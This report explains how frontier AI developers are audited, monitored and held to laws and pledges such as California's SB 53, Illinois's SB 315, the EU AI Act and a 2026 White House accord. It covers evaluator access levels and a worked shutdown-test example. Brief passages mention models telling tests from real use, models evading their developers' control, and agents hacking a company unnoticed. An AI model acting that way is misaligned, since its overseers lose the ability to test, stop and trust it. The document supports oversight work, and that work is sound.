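# Auditing, Monitoring and Incident Reporting for AGI and Other Advanced AI Systems

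## What audits, monitoring and incident reports are for

Auditing, monitoring and incident reporting are the main ways for outsiders to find out whether developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, follow the rules that apply to them. Those rules may come from a law, an international agreement or a developer's own published promises. Most concern severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control. Airlines and listed companies have been subject to outside examination for decades, but AI developers still largely choose their own examiners and set the terms of the examination.

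Outsiders need such checks because the developer knows far more about its systems than anyone who depends on them. The staff who train a model see its test results, the logs of its behaviour and the arguments over whether to release it, while customers and regulators see a product and some documents. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, add that directors, senior managers and employees on other projects often cannot tell whether their colleagues follow the company's safety framework. A safety framework is the set of published rules by which a developer measures severe risks and decides what to do about them. Rivals also have a stake, because some developers, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have already released.

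Much of what the developer knows ought to stay secret. A full account of how a model helps with chemical weapons would help someone make them, and a map of a company's computer defences would help a thief get past them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that openness alone cannot tell outsiders how far to trust a developer, especially since much of the material takes an expert to interpret. They propose an approach borrowed from other industries, in which a few independent people see the confidential material under controlled terms and publish a conclusion that everyone else can rely on. Companies already give financial auditors access to their accounts and hired hackers access to their networks on this basis.

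### AGI and the frontier model

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, but researchers have not agreed on a precise definition or a test for it. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", one of many definitions listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares models with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Experts disagree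 too. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) quotes one who dates AGI to the first large language models and another who thinks today's systems still do not qualify.

A rule that took effect "when a developer reaches AGI" would therefore lead first to a dispute over whether it applied. OpenAI and Microsoft had a trigger of this kind in their commercial contract until April 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), they rewrote the deal that month so that OpenAI's payments no longer depend on technical progress.

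Lawmakers and auditors work instead with the term "frontier model", meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. This threshold is crude because the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to what the model can do. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier models by capability, as those whose general performance is no more than a year behind the best, because capability bears more directly on risk. But a developer can estimate the operation count before training starts, and outsiders may be able to check it. California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to weigh both considerations in its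 yearly review of the definition. For now, then, the evidence on how to check AGI developers comes from work on how to check the makers of frontier models, supplemented by evidence from older industries.

### Who looks, at what, and for whom

In an evaluation, researchers give a model questions or staged situations and study its responses to learn what it can do or tends to do. An audit is an independent check of the developer's claims and conduct against stated criteria, using evidence that the public cannot see. That evidence may include evaluation results, training records, board minutes and interviews with staff. People in the field often use the two terms interchangeably.

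| Activity | Who acts | What they see | Who hears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer's testers or outside specialists | The model's responses to tests | The developer, then readers of any published results |
| Audit | Independent examiners, usually under contract | Non-public records, systems and staff | The developer's board, with a summary for outsiders |
| Monitoring | Mostly the developer's staff and software | Logs and changes while systems train and run | The developer's safety and security teams |
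| Incident reporting | The developer, sometimes a user or bystander | One event that did harm, nearly did, or broke a rule | An authority, a shared database or the public |
| Whistleblowing | An employee or contractor | Whatever that person's job brings into view | A regulator, an internal channel or the press |
| Inspection | Officials with legal or treaty powers | Sites, machines and files they are entitled to demand | The government or treaty body that sent them |

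Each activity covers a gap that the others leave. Evaluators may establish that a model can write working attack code but never learn whether anyone told the board. An auditor can find that out, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems, which is why monitoring is also needed. Unlike whistleblowers, auditors and evaluators depend on what the company gives them. Even so, an ordinary audit can draw out some of what employees know. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told outside reviewers about problems they had kept from upper management, but also expect some employees to keep quiet for fear of retaliation or of breaching a confidentiality agreement.

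### From a rule to a consequence

Audits, monitoring and incident reports each achieve little alone. Any scheme for holding a developer to its commitments needs six things in sequence: a rule, a claim that someone can check, evidence about the claim, a finding, a recipient for the finding, and a consequence. For example, a rule might require the developer to test each model for hacking ability before release.

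The rule gives everyone a standard to judge by. Without it, testers might discover that a model can break into hospital networks, but the company that sold the model would not have broken any rule.

Nobody could check compliance with a commitment to "test" a model before "release" as worded, because both terms are vague. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so a model that only the company's own engineers use has not been deployed, however much they use it. "Test" is even vaguer. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a puzzle benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Both scores are correct. Without more detail, a developer could run almost any test and truthfully say that it had tested the model. A checkable claim would specify the version of the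 model, the test, the tools and time the model had, and the last date before any customer could use it.

To verify the claim, an auditor needs evidence beyond the company's word, such as the test logs and proof that customers received the tested version. The testers would also want a version with its safeguards turned down, since a model trained to refuse hacking requests will score badly whether or not it can hack. They also need enough time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed on five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release and got four. A voluntary standard among evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

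Someone must then use the evidence to make two findings, whether the test took place as claimed and how dangerous the model proved to be. OpenAI made a finding about danger when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. The business newsletter The Hornet explains that this rating means the model can discover unknown weaknesses and exploit well-protected systems unaided.

A finding has to reach someone with the power to act on it and a reason to do so. A report that goes only to the team whose launch date depends on it may change nothing. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full text to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a shortened version.

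The last step is the consequence, which might be a repair, a fine, a lost contract or a delayed launch. Homewood and colleagues describe a range of responses to a finding of noncompliance, and in the least demanding one the company delays nothing. Developers sometimes stop themselves. OpenAI dropped the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Because OpenAI made that decision itself, it is weak evidence for what an outsider's finding could bring about against a company's wishes.

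New York City has tried the whole sequence on a humbler kind of AI. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a yearly independent "bias audit". The central claim is admirably checkable. The auditor computes an impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group, so that if 30% of women and 50% of men get through, the ratio for women is 0.6. The links on either side are weaker:

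- Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only nineteen audits appeared in the first six months. Since no outsider knows how many employers the law covers, nobody can say how many broke it.
- City officials left it to auditors to settle how they get access to the tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).
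- In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing faulty complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, as the law firm DLA Piper recounts in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### Compliance, adequacy and safety

If the developer runs the hacking test as promised, it has complied. But the rule sets no threshold, so a model could show strong hacking ability and go on sale the next day without breaking the rule. Homewood and colleagues therefore separate compliance reviews, which check whether a developer followed its rules, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the rules are good enough. Compliance reviewers compare records with commitments, whereas adequacy reviewers have to judge the danger itself and what precautions would reduce it to a tolerable level.

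Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but it mostly chooses the content itself. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' plans. A company may therefore find compliance easier if its framework demands less.

Showing that a system is safe is much harder than showing that it meets a standard. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner met the standards of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee (2020) blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. CBS News reported that several Boeing engineers and test pilots had raised concerns about the system behind the crashes, and that the company never fixed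 the problems.

The gap between having adequate rules and having a safe system is probably wider for AI, because test results generalize poorly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from a test beyond the specific setting in which it took place. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it is increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A developer can also break a rule without endangering anyone, for example by skipping a required hacking test on a model too weak to do harm.

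Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the public's habit of reading more into an audit than the auditor promised, such as taking a clean audit as proof that there was no fraud. An AI auditor who certifies compliance should expect readers to conclude that the system is safe.

### Missed violations and false accusations

Any check can mistakenly clear a developer that broke its rules or accuse one that kept them. Homewood and colleagues call the first error a "false positive", but in fields where a positive result indicates a problem, the same term means a false alarm. A missed violation gives the public, and often the company's own board, unwarranted confidence. A false accusation harms a developer that did nothing wrong and may make others less willing to grant access.

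When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false accusations. If developers make 1,000 claims and 50 are false, a check that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones will catch 40 violations and miss 10. It will also flag 95 true claims, so fewer than a third of its 135 accusations will be correct. An auditor who requires stronger proof before accusing anyone will make fewer false accusations but miss more violations. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence, which in practice means more access and more time. An audit report should therefore state its assurance level, which is how much confidence the conclusion deserves given what the auditor saw and what the auditor took on trust.

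An auditor who wants to keep a large client has a financial reason to be too lenient, although a reputation for rigour is also valuable. Two practices help prevent both undue leniency and undue harshness. A reviewer can report that the information was insufficient instead of giving a verdict, and can let the developer correct factual mistakes before publication but not negotiate the conclusion.

### Publication and verification

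Much current policy relies on developers to publish information about themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. It bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the full text for five years. An earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a later California Assembly analysis. The ban on false statements still deters some lying, but a developer can be punished only if someone discovers the lie.

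Major AI companies are publishing less information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which grades these companies on what they disclose, gave an average score of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the graders scored considerably higher. The score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company puts into disclosure, and a high score does not establish that the disclosures are true.

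In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, and its value depends on what the outsider is allowed to see. If a developer publishes the statement "we tested this model for hacking ability before release", readers can quote it, compare it with a rival's and hold the company to it later, but only someone with access to the logs can discover if the tested model was an earlier version than the one released.

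## Turning principles, laws and agreements into claims that can be checked

Ethical guidelines express values, but an auditor needs a claim that evidence could disprove. Turning a value into such a claim takes a series of decisions, many of them not technical. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence states that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. Most other guidelines contain a version of this idea, usually the principle that humans keep control of the system.

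### One principle worked through

Suppose an auditor has to check whether a developer honours this principle with a frontier AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The developer runs thousands of copies internally to write code and run experiments.

Control could mean that staff approve each important action in advance, can stop the model at any time, can retrain it if it behaves badly, or decide what the work is for. The auditor chooses the ability to stop the model because it is the easiest of these to observe. That choice is reasonable, but it is also a value judgement, because a company that can stop its agents at any time could still leave every important decision to them.

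The table follows the principle down to a verdict. The numbers are illustrative, and no law or standard prescribes them.

| Step | What the auditor writes down | The judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Humans keep control of the system | Control is worth some loss of speed |
| Criterion | After an authorized employee orders a stop, every copy named in the order ceases to act within 60 seconds and stays stopped until a person restarts it | The power to stop stands in for control, and a few employees stand in for "humans" |
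| Evidence | A list of running copies, the accounts each can use, staff permissions, logs of earlier stop orders | How hard to search for copies missing from the list |
| Test | 300 unannounced stop orders at random moments during real work | Which situations make a fair sample |
| Threshold | A failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence | How many failures people should tolerate |
| Rule | Pass with no failures, fail with one or more, no verdict if the list of copies proves incomplete | Who bears the cost of doubt |

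The figure of 300 comes from the chance that an unreliable system would pass every trial. If a stop order fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, that chance is (1 − *p*)^300, or about 5% for *p* = 1%. For equally strong support for a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Under this rule, even a system that fails on one order in a thousand has a 26% chance of failing the audit, because a single failure in 300 trials is enough. The auditor could allow one failure, but would then need about 470 trials to support the same 1% claim.

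Statistics alone are not enough to decide whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable. A company that issues 10,000 stop orders a year could expect 100 failures at that rate, which might be tolerable for agents that tidy spreadsheets but not for agents that hold the passwords to an electricity network. The 60-second limit also requires judgement, because a fast agent can do a great deal in a minute, but an instant halt might leave a hospital's records half moved.

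The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the model can tell a staged stop order from a real one, 300 trials without a failure are much weaker evidence. The test therefore uses unannounced orders during ordinary work.

The final claim covers much less than the principle did, because it concerns only the stops that somebody orders, not whether anybody would notice that a stop was needed. A developer could pass the stop test every time and still have an incident like the one in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the technology company Hugging Face. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), two members of Congress cited that incident as an example of AI systems launching cyberattacks without humans noticing or intervening.

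The claim also doesn't cover copies of the model on other companies' machines, the next version of the model, or whether a junior engineer working at night would be willing to halt a profitable system. An auditor can make the result less misleading by publishing only the narrow claim that "staff stopped the agents within a minute in 300 of 300 trials in March", not the broad claim that "humans remain in control".

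Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require developers of advanced AI systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut down those systems. To make this requirement checkable, someone would still have to specify how many seconds a shutdown may take.

### Existing commitments, from vague to precise

The UNESCO recommendation, which 193 states adopted, is addressed mainly to governments and is not binding. It sets no thresholds or deadlines for developers. An auditor could use it to check whether a government has reviewed its own policies, but could hardly use it to find a particular company in breach.

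The principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, come a little closer to claims that can be checked. Since a 2024 revision, they have called for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. An auditor could at least ask a developer to show the mechanism. But the principles call for these mechanisms only "as appropriate", and the developer is the first to decide what is appropriate.

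In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. The OECD launched a reporting framework for it in February 2025, in which companies answer a questionnaire about their practices and the OECD publishes the answers. Unlike the broader principles, these answers are statements by named companies about what they do, which an auditor with access to a company's records could check. However, the OECD does not audit the answers, and many of the questions ask how a company approaches a subject, so a company can answer honestly without committing itself to much.

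The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a treaty that binds states rather than developers. Each party must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, but each state has more freedom in how it deals with the rest of the private sector. An examiner could check whether a state has passed the necessary laws and set up an oversight body. Someone auditing a developer may find more to check in the voluntary Hiroshima questionnaire than in the treaty, because a binding agreement is not necessarily more precise than a voluntary one.

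The European Union's AI Act has both. Systems for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, must be designed so that a person can halt them "in a safe state", which partly addresses the worry about the hospital records. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers of such models must test them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and assess and reduce the risks.

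A Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It lists loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess, and describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, bring in independent outside evaluators unless certain exceptions apply, and send a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. An auditor could check each of these acts against a document or a date. The provider proposes the tiers, but the Commission can disagree. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

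California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely more heavily on the developer's own commitments. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to follow their own safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Both laws turn a company's promises into legal obligations that an investigator can check against its conduct, but neither requires the company to hire anyone to carry out that check.

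### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois added that step in SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the law's main difference from those of California and New York. The details below come from the statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

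The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an auditor begin a year later. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

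The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

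The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including the unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on company premises or restricting note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor, but payment may not depend on the result.

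In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. The report also covers the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the company may still make the redactions the Act permits.

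Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, making false statements about compliance and failing to follow the developer's own framework. For the smallest company that the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. For the largest developers it is negligible, so the publicity may hurt them more than the fine.

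The statute confines the audit to "this Section", which covers frameworks, transparency reports and public statements, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations. The duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would therefore examine the company's internal process for handling incidents but would have no statutory duty to check whether the company reported them to the state on time.

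The Act also does not define the hardest terms, control and meaningful oversight. One kind of catastrophic risk in the Act is a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, and another involves a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight". An Illinois auditor could test the 60-second stop claim as a legal commitment only if the developer had chosen to put a similar claim in its framework.

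### Auditing a developer against its own framework

An audit of compliance can give a worse record to the company with better safeguards if that company made the more specific commitment. Suppose one company's framework commits it to the full stop test, with no failures in 300 trials, while a rival promises only "appropriate measures to maintain human oversight". If the first company's agents ignore one stop order, it has broken its framework and may owe a penalty. The rival could still argue that its measures were appropriate even if its agents ignored 30.

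A developer can also change the promise. SB 315 lets it modify its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI weakened its framework in April 2025 by adding a provision that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The provision came with conditions, including that OpenAI publicly acknowledge the change, but an auditor who checked OpenAI against the revised text could not treat use of the provision as a breach.

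Defenders of this approach reply that a promise backed by a penalty is worth more than a better rule that nobody has managed to write. Legislators do not know the right threshold for a stop test, and a number they set in 2026 might be useless by 2028. In the meantime, a company that weakens its promises must do so publicly. The rules can also become stricter. The Illinois auditor may recommend improvements to the company's compliance processes, the company must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, and from 2029 the state agency will report each year on any changes it thinks the law needs.

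The reply is persuasive about specific promises. If a developer has written that an outside team will test every model before release, the attorney general can enforce that promise, whoever wrote it. The reply is much less persuasive about vague promises, because recommendations are not binding and the Act sets no minimum level of safety that a framework must meet. Whether the rules tighten therefore depends on later decisions by legislators.

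Another option is to judge every developer by one public standard. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, praised the first version of the federal FRONTIER Act for doing this. The bill set the standard as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk" and would have left competing private organizations, licensed by the government, to work out how to assess it. A shared standard would stop a company from passing just because it had promised little. But "adequate" needs the same chain of choices as "control", so the licensed verifiers would make many of the judgements that developers make now, and the government would have to notice if some verifiers were too lenient.

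### The White House accord

The pledge that six companies made at the White House on September 29, 2026, is called the Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI.) As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, the accord has four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from breaking into technical systems.
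2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and sees that the company fixes the problems.

This design is familiar from banking and corporate finance, where separate groups run the controls, check them and report to the board. It at least lets the auditor report to someone above the managers whose work is under review. But the accord lets the companies decide what the controls are, so the auditor will again measure each developer largely against standards that the industry wrote.

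The accord had no dates, but administration officials met the companies on December 3 and announced some, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, now appeared in its place. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the fourth layer is softer, since the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

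The order of these deadlines is awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to apply. As Stan points out, there is also no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on December 31, even if the first findings took two years.

The accord also does not commit anyone to publishing the findings, which go to the board. Early in 2027, an outsider will be able to check whether each company has announced a roadmap and perhaps who its auditor is, but not what the auditor was allowed to see or concluded.

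The accord has no penalty either. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the text mentions later legislation only as something that may make sense "over time". The law firm also warns that the companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards together could raise antitrust concerns.

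Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that the government will do more. He said in October that auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying, "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies." He pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Those laws could matter after someone has been harmed, but they give officials no obvious way to punish a company merely for skipping an audit it had volunteered for.

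### The FRONTIER Act and California's audit laws

A federal audit duty remains a proposal. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how the bill would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations. According to WLRN, it would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if that development posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

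Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, as of December 4, 2026, the new version contains no binding federal safety standards and Obernolte has not formally signed on to it, though Trahan says they are still talking. The new version would also leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the draft package that the two representatives released in June would, for three years, have overridden state laws on how companies build models. Trahan's office said then that the package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

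Illinois has prepared for a federal law. Under SB 315, the state agency can designate a federal regime that a developer may follow instead of the state's rules, but only if it includes independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois.

Two rival proposals would take more of the choices away from developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would subject models to government safety standards and let a federal AI centre require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The centre could use that power to choose the 60-second and 1% figures itself.

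None of these bills is law. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will struggle to pass them, partly because Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry.

California chose instead to regulate auditors without requiring audits. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary state credential for organizations that assess AI, and AB 1405, which creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. Both laws concern audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared that a separate Californian regime would fragment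 the rules.

Neither law requires developers to buy an audit. The main incentive is legal protection. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that, if someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, an audit under SB 813 will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. How much this protects the company will depend on the courts. A company with good controls might buy an audit in case it is sued, but one that expects a bad report has a strong reason to avoid creating evidence against itself.

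From January 1, 2029, auditors must register before carrying out one of these audits in California. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the state to open the register early, in 2027. He also asked for expert advice by mid-November on whether independent organizations should verify frontier developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and whether the state should verify a "kill switch" for their models. Making independent verification compulsory would close the main gap in SB 53, but Newsom asked only for recommendations.

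### Who decides whether the rule applies

A precise rule can still fail if the company decides for itself whether it is covered. New York City's Local Law 144, the bias audit law for hiring tools, sets a far more exact test than any of the frontier laws do. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, looking for the audit results and notices that the law requires. They found audit results from 18 employers and notices from 13.

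The study could not establish that more than 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. A tool meets the definition if its score is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can decide that the law does not apply, and it does not have to publish that decision or explain it to anyone.

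A missing audit might therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, uses one in a way the law does not cover, or is breaking the law. Anywhere from none to all of the 373 employers with no posted audit could be violating it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". This ambiguity also protects employers with poor impact ratios, who might rather risk a fine of $500 to $1,500 than publish evidence for a discrimination suit.

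Officials could narrow the range by demanding information that job applicants cannot see, but they made little use of this ability. The city's enforcement department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Frontier developers should be easier to keep track of. There are few of them, and a company cannot change whether it has passed 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue by redescribing how its staff make decisions. From January 2027, Illinois will also require large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state each year or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The agency will publish a list of those that have filed, so anyone can see if a company with a well-known frontier model is missing and ask why.

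But the frontier laws still leave developers some discretion. Under SB 315, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, and its framework must describe how it decides which modifications are substantial. Developers now alter their models every few weeks. A developer that classed most of these changes as minor would publish few reports, and an outsider who saw no report would again be unable to tell whether the developer had broken the rule or had decided the rule did not apply.

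## Deciding what the auditor may see

The Illinois law entitles an auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, which leaves the auditor and the company to argue over what is necessary. That depends on the violation the auditor is looking for. An auditor checking whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent needs little more than an account and permission to ask, but one checking whether managers overruled the safety team needs the managers' records.

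### Access to the model

Researchers usually divide access to a model into three kinds. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to question the model and read its outputs, which sometimes include its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. With grey-box access, the evaluator also sees some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers all the internals and lets the evaluator retrain the model.

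An auditor with black-box access can catch a product doing what the developer promised it would not do. If a developer promises that its model refuses to write working attack code, one working program proves the breach. A false claim that the model *cannot* write such code is harder to expose if the developer has trained the model to refuse, unless the developer also supplies a version that does not refuse. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers in cybersecurity and biology used models both with and without safeguards.

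Grey-box access helps auditors detect rare behaviour. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model might give a dangerous one-word answer only once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, whereas a grey-box tester can read its probability from a single reply. If users asked the product the same question a million times, it would give that answer about 100 times, so a claim that it "never" does so would be false. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using this access to build a statistical signature of the audited model and check that customers are getting the same model. That could expose a developer who submitted one version for testing and sold another. Grey-box access would not expose a false claim that the safeguards survive tampering, because the auditor cannot try to train them away.

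A white-box auditor can try that, and can also calculate which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer instead of guessing. But an auditor with complete access to one model learns nothing from it about another that the developer runs in a different data centre and has not mentioned.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Drawing on that work, Charnock and colleagues, whose co-authors include Casper, add that evaluators who see only outputs can miss vulnerabilities and dangerous abilities that the internals would reveal, and that evaluators without technical information struggle to verify what the developer reports about its model. The case for more access is strongest when a developer claims that a model is unable to do something. Black-box access may be enough to establish a breach, since one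 successful attack proves that the model can attack, but it is rarely enough to rule one out, because even a hundred failures may only mean that the tester prompted the model badly. Black-box access does put few of the developer's secrets at risk, and a tester who also has the chain of thought and a version of the model without refusals can make a fair estimate of the worst it can do.

Charnock and colleagues add that the kind of access matters less if the evaluator knows little about the model or has no time. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The paper proposes three access levels for tests of dangerous abilities:

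- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, and might suit a much larger jump in ability or a release decision that depends on the test results.

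The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice" at AL1, "the state of the art" at AL2 and "more innovative" processes at AL3. Confusingly, this makes "best practice" the lowest of the three. The matching is their own interpretation, and they expect that it may change.

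### Access to the organization

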